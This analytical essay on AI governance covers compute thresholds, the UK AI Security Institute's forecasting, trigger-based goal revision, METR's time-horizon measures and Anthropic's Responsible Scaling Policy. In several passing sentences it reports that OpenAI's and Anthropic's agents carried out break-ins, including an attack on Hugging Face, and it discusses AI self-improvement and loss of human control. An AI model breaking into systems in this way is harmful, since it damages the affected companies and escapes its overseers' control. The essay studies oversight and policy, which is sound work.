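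This objection has some force, but the two plans depend on AI progress in different ways. A team that fine-tuned frontier models became less useful because of faster progress. A proof checker should become more useful, because there will be more AI-written software to check and better AI to find the proofs. If progress stalls, people can still use the tools on smaller problems. The plan also depends less than most on AI being trustworthy, since the checker rejects a bad proof whoever wrote it. The remaining weakness is that an AI helping to write the requirements could leave something out, and the checker would then approve a system that is unsafe in a way the requirements don't cover.

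Ammann's list of questions to keep revisiting includes the pace of progress and whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030. This is better than relying on the idea of stopping to come up in conversation, but it leaves open what result would make ARIA change course again.

### Thresholds based on training compute

Governments made a similar assumption about AI progress when they used training compute, the number of arithmetic operations needed to train a model, as a proxy for danger. For most language models it is roughly

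$$C\approx 6ND,$$

where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model (its parameters) and $D$ is the number of word fragments, called tokens, that it learns from. Meta trained its Llama 3.1 model, with 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which comes to $3.8\times10^{25}$ operations.

In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or more than $10^{23}$ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. The EU's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ operations. Developers of such models have extra duties, such as testing them and reporting serious incidents.

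There were practical reasons for choosing this proxy. Models trained with more computation had generally been more capable, and a developer can estimate the total before training starts, when there is no model to test. Training at this scale also costs millions of dollars, so the thresholds don't affect universities and small companies. But nobody had shown that danger begins at either threshold. The EU's threshold was slightly below the estimated figure for GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time. The American threshold was above the figure for every model then known, so that it would apply to the next generation.

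Three developments have since weakened the link between training compute and ability.

The most straightforward is efficiency. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, with a 95% interval of roughly five to 14 months. At that rate, two years of progress would let a developer match a model trained with $10^{25}$ operations by using only

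$$10^{25}\times2^{-24/8}=1.25\times10^{24}.$$

An early example is V3, a model the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. Its training used about $3.3\times10^{24}$ operations, a third of the EU threshold. DeepSeek reported that V3 did better on most tests than Llama 3.1, whose training used almost four times the threshold.

Another development is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a larger one. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported distilling its R1 reasoning model into one with 32 billion parameters, which solved 73% of the problems from an American mathematics competition. A model of the same size that DeepSeek trained by trial and error, without R1's answers, solved 47%. Distillation lets a small model benefit from computation that went into a large one. The EU partly accounts for this by counting the computation used to generate synthetic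 training data.

Finally, developers now let models use much more computation on each answer. A model with 100 billion parameters uses about $2\times10^{11}$ operations per token. If it reasons for 100,000 tokens instead of 1,000, it uses 100 times as much computation and may solve much harder problems, with no change in the total computation used to train it.

Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released that February, even though GPT-5 was more capable. OpenAI does not publish its training compute totals. The company had found that it could get more from extra training in reasoning than from a larger initial training run. A regulator who ranked the two models by training compute would therefore have given more attention to the weaker one. Epoch AI expected GPT-6 to need more training compute than GPT-4.5.

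### A first filter

A compute threshold still separates models by training compute even if compute becomes a poorer guide to danger. By June 2025 Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models trained with over $10^{25}$ operations, so the EU's threshold no longer picked out a few exceptional systems. Meanwhile, more efficient models could match their capabilities while staying below the threshold. Regulators would have to lower the threshold to cover those efficient models, but raise it to keep the list short.

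*On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Sara Hooker, 2024) argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly. Defenders of thresholds mostly accept this. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, 2024) recommended using compute only as an initial filter, to decide which models to examine further. Tests of those models would then determine what safeguards they need.

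The defence is persuasive as long as the filter misses few dangerous models. Suppose developers release 200 models a year, 10 of them dangerous, and the 30 models above the threshold include eight of those 10. Regulators can then find most of the dangerous models by testing 30 models instead of 200. If efficiency improves until the 30 include only four dangerous models, the filter misses six of the 10. Regulators who test only models above the threshold would find half as many dangerous ones as before, and might take this as good news. To estimate how many the filter misses, they would have to test a random sample of the models below the threshold.

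The EU AI Act gives the Commission the power, and where necessary the duty, to amend the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, using other evidence such as test results and the number of users, and a developer whose model is above it can argue that the model is an exception. The EU is better prepared than ARIA was because it has a legal way to change its goal, but the law doesn't name a result that would oblige the Commission to act.

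The American threshold lasted until January 2025, when President Trump revoked the order that contained it. California adopted the same figure of $10^{26}$ later that year in its law on frontier developers. From 2027, a state agency must consider every year whether the law's definitions need updating.

### Measuring surprise

The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, its founding document for the institute, published in November 2023, set the unusual aim of minimising surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The aim assumes that people who test the latest models can foresee such advances, and that ministers will be better prepared if they hear about them early.

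Surprise sounds too vague to measure, but information theory has a formula for it. If a forecaster gave an outcome a probability $p$ and it then happens, the surprise, measured in bits, is

$$\log_2\frac{1}{p}.$$

An outcome with a forecast probability of 50% carries one bit of surprise, and one with a probability of 1% carries 6.6 bits.

Suppose that, before testing a new model, the institute forecasts the longest hacking task it will complete on its own.

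| Longest task | Forecast probability | Surprise if it happens |
|---|---|---|
| Under 2 hours | 20% | 2.3 bits |
| 2 to 4 hours | 50% | 1.0 bit |
| 4 to 8 hours | 25% | 2.0 bits |
| Over 8 hours | 5% | 4.3 bits |

If these probabilities are right, the institute should expect an average surprise of about 1.7 bits over many such forecasts. It can't reduce this to zero, because the future is uncertain. But if its average is 3 bits, it has been too confident or has systematically expected the wrong thing. It also can't do well by being vague, since giving each outcome 25% would always score 2 bits.

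The AI Security Institute's published estimates of cyber ability show what such a record might look like. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 estimated that the length of hacking tasks AI can complete without help was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, with newer models included, the estimated doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. The strongest models released since then have improved faster still, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

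The difference is large enough to matter for planning. Over a year, the two doubling times imply growth by factors of

$$2^{12/8}\approx2.8\qquad\text{and}\qquad2^{12/4.7}\approx5.9.$$

If a department prepared its defences for the slower rate, it would face AI able to complete tasks twice as long as the department had planned for, and more than four times as long after two years.

A doubling time describes the trend so far, and AISI's earlier estimate may have been a good summary of the data available at the time, so it would be unfair to call it a failed forecast. Progress then exceeded the trend twice. If forecasts were equally likely to be too high or too low, two errors in the same direction would happen half the time, so this is weak evidence of bias. To build a proper forecasting record, AISI would have to publish probabilities before each round of tests and score them afterwards.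 Comparing its scores with those of a simple forecast, such as one that assumes last year's trend will continue, would show whether AISI's expertise improves its forecasts.

Even a good record would only show that AISI itself was seldom surprised, but its aim was to reduce surprise for the rest of the country. To measure that, the government could give AISI's confidential briefing to a random half of 40 officials, then ask all 40 to forecast next year's AI developments. If the briefed officials later averaged 2.3 bits of surprise and the others 3.1, the briefing would have reduced surprise by 0.8 bits. That would be an estimate of AISI's impact, which can't be worked out from the number of models it has tested.

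### From safety to security

AISI's stated mission has changed since its founding. A year in, Ilott and Leung described it as equipping governments with "an empirical understanding of the safety of advanced AI systems". The AI Security Institute now aims to equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks, and also develops and tests ways to reduce those risks. The new wording describes the institute's work better but makes failure harder to establish. Events can show that a government was surprised, but it is much less clear what would show that it lacked a scientific understanding.

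The government changed the institute's name and emphasis in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference. In a letter to a parliamentary committee ten days later, Kyle (2025) wrote that the name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. His examples did not include chatbots that give biased advice or promote skewed views, which the founding document had also covered.

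All of Kyle's examples involve people using AI to do harm. In 2026 much of the alarm came instead from the break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's own agents. A programme confined to Kyle's list would have missed this danger, but AISI kept studying whether people can monitor and control AI systems. Its new name therefore suggested a narrower programme than the one it was running.

### The letter of November 2026

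The change in emphasis is clear from *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026), written by AISI's directors and published on 30 November. Its main warning was about control of AI rather than misuse. The directors wrote that AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models and that, as a result, the prospect of "recursive" self-improvement, in which AI develops better AI without human involvement, had "come a lot closer in recent months", as The Straits Times reported.

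In the letter, AISI warned the prime minister of a danger before it had arrived. Burnham took the warning to a parliamentary committee and said he would seek an agreement among the G20 countries in 2027. This is how an institute founded to prevent surprise should work. But if the danger came much closer within a few months, the speed may have surprised AISI too.

A record of forecasts would help to decide between these readings. If AISI had put the chance of such rapid progress at 40% a year earlier, the letter would confirm that its forecasts were useful, whereas a 2% forecast would make the letter an honest correction of a bad forecast. Like AISI's belief about human control, the warning has no date or probability. AISI could add, for example, a 30% chance that some developer will train a new frontier model by the end of 2027 without human researchers choosing the methods. The figure would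 be rough, but next year's letter could be compared with it.

### Does AISI's mandate still fit?

AISI's founders assumed that companies would let it see their models. In 2024 this reliance on voluntary access looked temporary. Ilott and Leung wrote that the government planned to give the institute a basis in law, which they called critical to its "power and independence". Two years later the institute still depends on companies' cooperation. In September 2026 Burnham faced questions in Parliament about a model that Anthropic had reportedly withheld, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

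That autumn, critics began to ask whether understanding the risks was enough. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) carried a headline asking whether the institute was "still fit for purpose" as calls for regulation grew. In a letter published by the UK Parliament, a committee asked the government whether companies' voluntary commitments were still sufficient after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Ministers promised new protections in October, but ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards in the face of advanced AI* quotes Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, objecting that they included "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers".

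There is a case for leaving AISI's mandate alone. AISI is the best-funded body of its kind. Mint's *AI oversight* puts its funding at about £66 million a year, and The Star reported in May that other governments were treating it as a blueprint. Companies may also be more open with scientists who can't punish them. If AISI could fine a developer for what its testers found, the developer's lawyers would probably want to control what the testers saw.

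This argument supports denying AISI enforcement powers, but it doesn't justify letting companies decide whether to give it access. Parliament could require developers to submit frontier models for testing before release in Britain and give a separate regulator any power to punish them. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in August that he would consider regulation to force such testing if it became necessary, according to ITPro's *Reports*. But a developer could avoid a British law by not releasing a model in Britain, and the law could not easily reach models that companies use only internally.

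Access to the newest models matters more for preventing surprise than for most of AISI's other work. An institute can do good research on safeguards with last year's models, but it can't use them to find out what the newest one can do. If AISI tested 19 of the year's 20 most capable models, its annual count would look excellent, even if the one it missed was the one ministers most needed to know about.

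## Methods for revising goals and keeping measures comparable

ARIA avoided spending £18 million on an outdated plan because a colleague happened to ask the right question in time. A programme can depend less on luck by deciding in advance what would make it reconsider its goal. It also needs a way to compare figures from before and after a revision, because a change of measure can look like progress or hide real progress.

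### Listing what a plan assumes

Dewar (2002), in *Assumption-based planning*, describes a method from RAND, an American research institute, for finding the weak points of a plan. Its purpose is to make planners face their uncertainties honestly, which Dewar distinguishes from working out how likely the plan is to succeed. RAND's *Assumption-Based Planning* (2002) traces many unwelcome surprises to an assumption that an organisation's leaders had forgotten they were making. The method has five steps:

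1. List the assumptions behind the plan.
2. Pick out those that are both load-bearing and vulnerable. An assumption is load-bearing if the plan would have to change significantly without it, and vulnerable if plausible events could make it fail during the plan's lifetime.
3. For each of these, choose signposts, which are warning signs that the assumption is failing.
4. Plan shaping actions, which try to keep the assumption true.
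5. Plan hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

A hypothetical three-year programme with 20 staff starts in January 2027. At that point, people successfully misuse AI for hacking 1,000 times a month, 900 times through chatbots and 100 times through autonomous agents. The programme aims to bring the monthly total below 800 by the last quarter of 2029. It plans to improve chatbot safeguards until chatbot misuse falls to 450 a month. Every quarter, staff estimate chatbot and agent misuse from a random sample of the developers' records.

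| Assumption | Load-bearing? | Vulnerable? |
|---|---|---|
| Agent misuse will stay below 350 a month | Yes: above 350, the total exceeds 800 even if the chatbot work succeeds | Yes: people are using agents more |
| Developers will go on sharing their records | Yes: the estimates depend on them | Yes: sharing is voluntary |
| Hacking will remain illegal | Yes | No |
| The programme can hire two more testers | No: the work would only go a little slower | Yes |

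Only the assumptions about agents and records need signposts. The quarterly estimate can serve as the signpost for agents. As a shaping action, the programme could persuade developers to make agents ask for confirmation before they scan someone else's network. As a hedge, two staff members could learn to test agents, and the programme could write its access agreements to cover agents from the start. For the records, a late delivery would be a signpost, and a contract with an outside monitoring firm would be a hedge.

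The same exercise would probably have identified the assumption that ended ARIA's machine-learning award, which was that ordinary frontier models would not soon acquire the skills ARIA meant to pay for. But people can't list assumptions they haven't noticed, so it helps to have outsiders make their own list.

### When one course should give way to another

Assumption-based planning warns planners that a plan is in trouble, but it helps less with deciding when to switch and what to switch to. *Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) combines adaptive policymaking, which grew out of assumption-based planning, with a method from Dutch water management. A tipping point is the set of conditions under which an action no longer meets its objectives. The action's "sell-by date" is when those conditions arrive, which depends on how the future turns out. A rough estimate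 is enough, such as 50 years from now, and between 40 and 60 in almost any case. Planners then draw a diagram, similar to a metro map, of the actions available after each tipping point.

Their example is the IJsselmeer, a large lake that supplies much of the Netherlands with fresh water. They estimate that the present system will suffice for about 30 years and that improvements could add another ten. After that, the Dutch might raise the lake and its dikes together, so that surplus water could still drain into a rising sea and the lake could store more water for droughts. Or they might install very large pumps and keep the lake at its present level, which would rule out storing more water by raising it. A map shows where one choice would rule out another before anyone spends money on it.

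There is little evidence that either method leads to better results. Haasnoot and colleagues tested theirs on a simplified version of the Dutch problem. They acknowledge that following a single plan over time can't show that the method behind it works, because no one can observe how a different plan would have done.

In the hacking programme, the chatbot plan reaches its tipping point when agent misuse passes 350 a month. If agent misuse starts at 100 and multiplies by $g$ each year, that happens after

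$$t=\frac{\ln 3.5}{\ln g}\ \text{years}.$$

If agent misuse grows by 50% a year, the plan will not go out of date before the programme ends. If misuse doubles every year, the plan goes out of date in October 2028, and if it triples, in February 2028.

The programme has to act before the tipping point, so it needs a trigger that goes off early enough. The estimates arrive about two months after the middle of the quarter they describe, and the team needs four months to review the plan, retrain and start work on agents. That makes six months. To have that much warning even if agent misuse is tripling every year, the programme should set the trigger at

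$$\frac{350}{3^{6/12}}\approx 200\ \text{misuses a month}.$$

It also decides in January 2027 that, if the review confirms the rise, twelve staff will move to work on agents and eight will stay to maintain the chatbot safeguards.

### The programme in its second year

During 2027, agent misuse rises slowly to 130 a month. Companies then start giving agents to all their employees, and the estimate rises to 165 in the first quarter of 2028 and 210 in the second. The second-quarter figure arrives on 15 July and activates the trigger. At that rate of growth, agent misuse will pass 350 a month in late November, which leaves just enough time.

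Chatbot misuse has meanwhile fallen to 600 and is on course for 450. If the programme kept to its plan, and agent misuse kept growing by 27% a quarter, it would meet its chatbot target at the end of 2029. Agents would by then account for about 890 misuses a month, and the total would be about 1,340, a third higher than at the start. The review therefore replaces the target:

> In the last quarter of 2029, people will successfully misuse AI for hacking fewer than 800 times a month, including no more than 600 times through chatbots. An interim limit of 300 a month applies to agents from the first quarter of 2029.

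The programme has kept its original overall limit of 800. The chatbot target is now easier, so the programme should also keep reporting its chatbot result against the earlier target of 450. The programme may still fail, because if chatbot misuse stays at 600, agent misuse has to end up below 200 to meet the overall limit, and nobody has shown that this is possible.

### Calendar reviews and triggers

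Many organisations review their goals once a year. An annual review in January 2028 would have found 130 agent misuses a month and no reason to change anything. The next review, in January 2029, would have come six months after the trigger and about six weeks after the tipping point.

Triggers have errors of their own, because the estimates are uncertain. Suppose agent misuse had stayed at 150 a month throughout, and the standard error of each quarterly estimate was 25. An estimate would then exceed 200 by chance in about 2% of quarters. Over the programme's 12 quarters, the chance of at least one false alarm is

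$$1-0.977^{12}\approx 24\%.$$

Requiring two high estimates in a row would cut this to under 1%, but it would delay the alarm when the danger was real. In the example, the alarm would most likely have come in mid-October, six weeks before the tipping point, but the team needs four months' warning. Even the single-estimate rule could have been late, because if the true figure for the second quarter was 210, the estimate had a one-in-three chance of falling below 200.

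How many false alarms a programme should accept depends on their consequences. If a high estimate only requires the programme to hold a review, a false alarm wastes a few weeks of a few people's time. The programme can then use a sensitive trigger for reviews and keep the stricter test, two high estimates in a row, for changes that would be hard to undo.

Annual reviews are still worth having because a trigger covers only the assumptions that someone thought to list. At a review, people can also look for changes that nobody expected.

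### A common trigger for faster AI research

The capability thresholds in AI companies' safety frameworks are a kind of trigger. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (July 2026), Anterola, Ball and colleagues proposed a way to turn the companies' differing thresholds into common minimum ones that outsiders could audit. For misuse, they would base thresholds on expected harm, which is the number of attempts multiplied by the chance of success and the harm per success. They calculated this for cyber-attacks using illustrative figures, but concluded that the evidence on biological weapons was too weak to support a number.

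For AI that speeds up AI research, they propose a threshold based on the rate of progress. A company crosses it if a model causes progress at least five times faster than trend for at least three months. With $C$ for a model's capability score and $t$ for its release date, the test compares the newest model $n$ with an earlier one $k$ releases back, at least three months older:

$$\frac{C_n-C_{n-k}}{t_n-t_{n-k}}\ \ge\ 5r_0,$$

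where $r_0$ is the trend in a fixed period, such as 2024. The period has to be fixed. Suppose progress each year is 1.5 times as fast as the year before. A company that always used the previous year as its baseline would report a ratio of 1.5 forever, although after four years progress would be five times as fast as at the start.

Anterola and colleagues tried the rule on Claude Mythos Preview. The model scored 161 on Anthropic's index, compared with 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which was released 134 days earlier. This is a gain of 43.6 points a year, 2.7 times the trend of 16.4, so the model did not cross the threshold.

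Anterola and colleagues admit that the threshold is backward-looking. The new model's score reflects research done before that model existed, so it can't include any speed-up from the model itself. With a minimum window of three months, a company that meets the test exactly has already made 15 months' worth of ordinary progress by the time anyone can establish it. Anterola and colleagues call the threshold conservative and argue that every company should therefore be willing to accept it as a floor. It does reduce the risk of wrongly accusing a company, but it also leaves regulators less time to react.

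A slower, longer acceleration might never trigger the rule. Anthropic's own threshold is two years of progress in one year. Anterola and colleagues treat this as equivalent to five times the trend for three months, since either adds 12 months of extra progress. But a company that doubled its rate of progress and kept it there would meet Anthropic's threshold after a year without ever reaching five times the trend.

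Anthropic said in August that it did not believe its models had reached its threshold, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, and invited METR, a nonprofit evaluator, to examine the claim. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Over a full year, that rate would add 10.8 months of extra progress, with an interval of 6 to almost 22 months. The interval includes values on both sides of Anthropic's threshold, but Anthropic is not close to the threshold under the five-times rule. Ajeya Cotra of METR thought that Anthropic had already crossed its own threshold, according to a comment quoted in thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

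The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, as they explain in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Infobae reports that they also thought progress before October 2025 might have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the acceleration. Their estimate was higher than the 1.7 Anthropic had published with an earlier model, partly because they included models Anthropic had not released. A trigger that uses only public releases would miss those models, and a company could put off crossing it by delaying a release. Anterola and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest outside audits.

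One way to catch both kinds of acceleration is to count extra progress directly. A review could be due whenever a company gains 12 months of progress beyond the trend within any 12-month period, whether suddenly or gradually.

### Joining an old series to a new one

A trigger based on a trend needs scores that are comparable over several years, and few measures last that long. When a programme replaces one, it can run both for a while and use the overlap to join them. Suppose the old measure reads 80 in the year that the new one reads 20, and a year later the new one reads 30. The linked value, on the old scale, is

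$$80\times\frac{30}{20}=120.$$

The new measure rose by half, so the linked series rises by half. Statisticians use this method to extend price indices when the basket of goods changes.

The calculation assumes that the old measure would also have risen by half and stayed four times as large as the new one. If the two measures instead kept a constant difference of 60, the old one would have read 90. Staff can't tell from a single year of overlap which assumption is right. With three years, they can check whether the ratio holds steady, say at 4.1, 3.9 and 4.0, or drifts from 4 to 3 to 2, in which case they shouldn't link the measures at all.

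Errors in the overlap year also carry over to every later value. If each of the two readings is uncertain by 10%, their ratio is uncertain by about 14%. That error remains in the series however precise the new measure is, and each further link adds another.

Linking is wrong when the new measure counts something different. If 80 was the number of chatbot misuses per million sessions and 20 the number of agent break-ins per million hours, the formula would still give 120, but that number would measure neither. The programme should end one series, start the other, and show the gap. The hacking programme doesn't need to link anything, because it has counted both kinds of misuse in the same unit since January 2027 and can add them up for every quarter.

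### Comparing models that took different tests

AI models pose a harder version of the problem, because the tests that were useful for a model from 2023 are too easy for one from 2026. Examiners deal with pupils who sat different papers by using item response theory, which estimates the ability of each pupil and the difficulty of each question together. In a common version, the chance that someone of ability $\theta$ gets a question of difficulty $d$ right is

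$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(\theta-d)}},$$

where $a$ is how sharply the question separates strong pupils from weak ones. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%.

The Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, applies this idea to AI, with models as the pupils and whole benchmarks as the questions. In an invented example, models A and B were tested on different benchmarks, but an older model, C, was tested on both.

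| | Easy test | Hard test |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 88% | |
| Model B | | 50% |
| Model C | 50% | 12% |

If the easy test's difficulty is set at 0 and $a$ is 1 for both tests, model C's 50% on the easy test gives it an ability of 0. Its 12% on the hard test then puts that test's difficulty at 2. Model A's 88% on the easy test implies an ability of 2, and so does model B's 50% on the hard one, so the two are equally capable although their scores are 38 points apart. Model C took both tests, so it links them in the same way as the overlap year in the last example. Epoch has many models and benchmarks with partly overlapping results, and it looks for the values that best fit all the results at once.

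The index can therefore continue as old benchmarks saturate and new ones replace them, which is why Anterola and colleagues chose it for their threshold. They cite a finding by the index's developers that the slope of progress depends little on which benchmarks are included. The level of a score does depend on them. Anthropic uses its own selection of benchmarks, so its score of 161 for Mythos isn't comparable with a score on Epoch's public index.

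Using one number for ability also assumes that a model that is better at one thing is generally better at others. If a company trained a model only to write software, a scale built from software tests would be a poor measure of its ability in biology. Tests also provide little information when models score close to the maximum. In the formula, the step from 98% to 99% represents about 18 times as much ability as the step from 50% to 51%, so one badly written question can greatly change a top model's estimated ability.

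### METR's time horizon

METR measures difficulty by how long a task takes people. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, in the working time of a human expert, at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, it doesn't describe how long a model can work alone, and the tasks are mostly self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The formula resembles the one for exams:

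$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(\ln h-\ln t)}},$$

where $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ is how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The horizon for 80% success is $h\times(1/4)^{1/\beta}$. For a model with a 50% horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 0.6, that is only about 1.2 hours.

METR has revised the measure several times, for different reasons. In January it released version 1.1 (METR, 2026), which raised the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. People had completed only five of those 31 under timed conditions, and METR estimated the length of the rest. It then retested 14 of its 33 models. Some of the results are below, in minutes.

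| Model | Old suite | New suite | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 | 3.6 | −57% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 | 101 | +18% |
| o3 | 94 | 121 | +29% |
| GPT-5 | 138 | 214 | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 320 | +11% |

The new values mostly fall within the old margins of error, but they are lower for older models and higher for newer ones. The estimated doubling time since 2023 therefore fell from 165 days to 131, although METR based both estimates on mostly the same models. METR thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones.

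The table also shows how the overlap method could go wrong. Claude Opus 4.1 had a horizon of 114 minutes on the old suite, and METR didn't retest it. Linking through GPT-4 would give it 48 minutes on the new suite, while linking through GPT-5 would give it 177. Linking through Claude Opus 4, the most closely related model, would give it 134, which is more believable but still a guess. Retesting models, as METR did for 14, is much better. Some models were no longer available, so this wasn't always possible. For three early ones, including GPT-2, METR kept the old values and labelled them as such.

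The revision of 3 March 2026 corrected a mistake in METR's software, an unnecessary penalty that made the fitted curves too shallow. Removing it lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Claude Opus 4.6's fell from about 14.5 hours, the figure given in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, to just under 12. A correction like this needs no linking, because the tasks and test results stay the same and METR can recalculate the whole series.

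Later that month, METR (2026) analysed how much the figures depended on other choices. Leaving out the tasks that anyone can look up online lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to about seven. Counting every task under 15 minutes as a success lowered it to nine hours, even though this improved the model's score. The model had occasionally failed very easy tasks, and those failures had flattened its curve and lengthened its estimated horizon. The published margins of error, often a factor of two in each direction, are wide enough to cover most such differences.

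In a progress report for February, METR (2026) described even the larger suite as "nearly saturated", and no task in it was longer than 30 hours. When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. A programme that had set a trigger at 40 hours, about a working week, could not have told from this chart whether a model had reached it. A trigger has to lie within the range that its measure covers reliably, preferably with some margin.

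METR published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. The new suite includes much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. The one-week figure is not directly comparable with March's 12 hours because they come from different suites. Determining how much of the rise is real requires results from both suites for the same models, as in January.

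METR also added tasks that call for judgement. It asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results don't measure the time horizon, so they belong in a separate series.

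*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the writer Ramez Naam, argues that forecasts extrapolated from METR's chart greatly overstate the length of real research task that AI can handle. It cites internal OpenAI data, in which the length of real tasks that AI completed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. A programme worried about automated research should therefore also use such company data as a signpost, if it can get them, though this doesn't make METR's series inconsistent over time.

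### What to record at each revision

Rebaselining means replacing a goal's baseline or measure while keeping the old figures and the reason for the change on record. The record can be short, like this one for the hacking programme.

| Entry | Record |
|---|---|
| Date | 14 August 2028 |
| Old measure and target | Chatbot misuses a month; 450 by the last quarter of 2029 |
| New measure and target | Chatbot and agent misuses a month; below 800 by the last quarter of 2029, with chatbots at 600 or less |
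| Old measure during the overlap | 900 in January 2027; 600 in the second quarter of 2028 |
| New measure during the overlap | 1,000 in January 2027; 810 in the second quarter of 2028 |
| Reason | Agent misuse reached 210 a month, above the trigger of 200 set in January 2027 |
| Method of joining | None needed; staff counted both kinds of misuse from the start |
| Approved by | A named person outside the programme |

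With both sets of values, a reader can see that misuse has fallen by 33% on the old measure and by 19% on the new one, and that the difference comes from the definition. A programme that keeps only the new figures permanently loses that comparison. Programmes should also keep their test questions, code and raw results. METR could correct its March mistake for models it had tested long before because it still had the data from every run.

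## Telling a justified revision from a lowered standard

A complete record shows what a programme changed, but readers still have to judge whether the change was right. A fixed goal may track the wrong risk, as the chatbot target in the hacking programme would have done by 2029. But if the owner can change the goal at will, they aren't held to it and can drop it whenever failure looks likely.

Dropping goals also makes a programme's record look better than it is. Suppose a programme sets 20 goals, meets ten and will miss the other ten. If it withdraws eight of those before their deadlines, it can report success on ten goals out of 12, or 83%, when the true figure is 50%. Each withdrawal may have a sensible explanation, so an outsider who looks at them one at a time may see nothing wrong.

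### Five tests

A revision is much more credible if the programme gave its reason before it knew the result than if the reason first appeared after a missed deadline. A trigger set in advance is the best evidence that the reason came first, because nobody could have tailored it to the outcome. The hacking programme wrote down its limit for agent misuse 18 months before agents exceeded it. ARIA had no trigger, but it cancelled its machine-learning award before there was any result to hide.

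One test of a revision is whether the new goal covers more of the present risk than the old one. For example, a goal for chatbots and agents together covers more than a goal for chatbots alone. The difficulty is that the programme that wants to change its goal is usually also the one estimating the present risk.

*Would the programme have met the old goal?* The two possible answers are not equally informative. Suppose that programmes with honest reasons for a revision would have met the old goal half the time, and programmes that are lowering a standard would have met it only 5% of the time. (Both figures are invented.) Learning that the old goal was within reach, or that it was not, multiplies the odds that the revision is honest by

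$$\frac{0.50}{0.05}=10\qquad\text{or}\qquad\frac{0.50}{0.95}\approx0.53.$$

A programme that revises a goal it was about to meet deserves a good deal of trust. If it was about to miss the goal, that warrants only a little extra suspicion, because moving staff to a new danger will often cause a programme to miss its old goal.

*Who approved the change?* Approval means most when it comes from someone who loses nothing if the programme fails.

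*Does the programme still publish its result on the old goal?* This test takes the least effort to pass and is the easiest to check. Publishing the old result lets readers apply the other tests themselves, though it doesn't make a bad revision good.

A revision that lowers a standard can still be justified if the old standard was impossible to meet or would have done harm. Anthropic argued roughly this in 2026 when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

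### What Anthropic had promised

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) in September 2023 as a set of if-then commitments. If a model reached a named level of dangerous ability, the company would strengthen its safeguards. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), in force until February 2026, describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

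One threshold was the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Once a model reached it, Anthropic had to apply a set of safeguards, called ASL-3, against misuse and theft of the model. Another threshold was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. Once a model reached that one, the company had to apply ASL-3 security and make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models to acceptable levels.

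If Anthropic couldn't show that a model was safely below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. If the safeguards weren't ready, it could use equally protective interim measures. Failing that, it had to withdraw the model. It also had to pause training any model at least as capable until its security was good enough.

The policy was looser than this suggests. Anthropic never defined the safeguards for its highest thresholds. From October 2024, a footnote also allowed it to lower its safeguards if a competitor had crossed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI governance institute, describes this escape clause.

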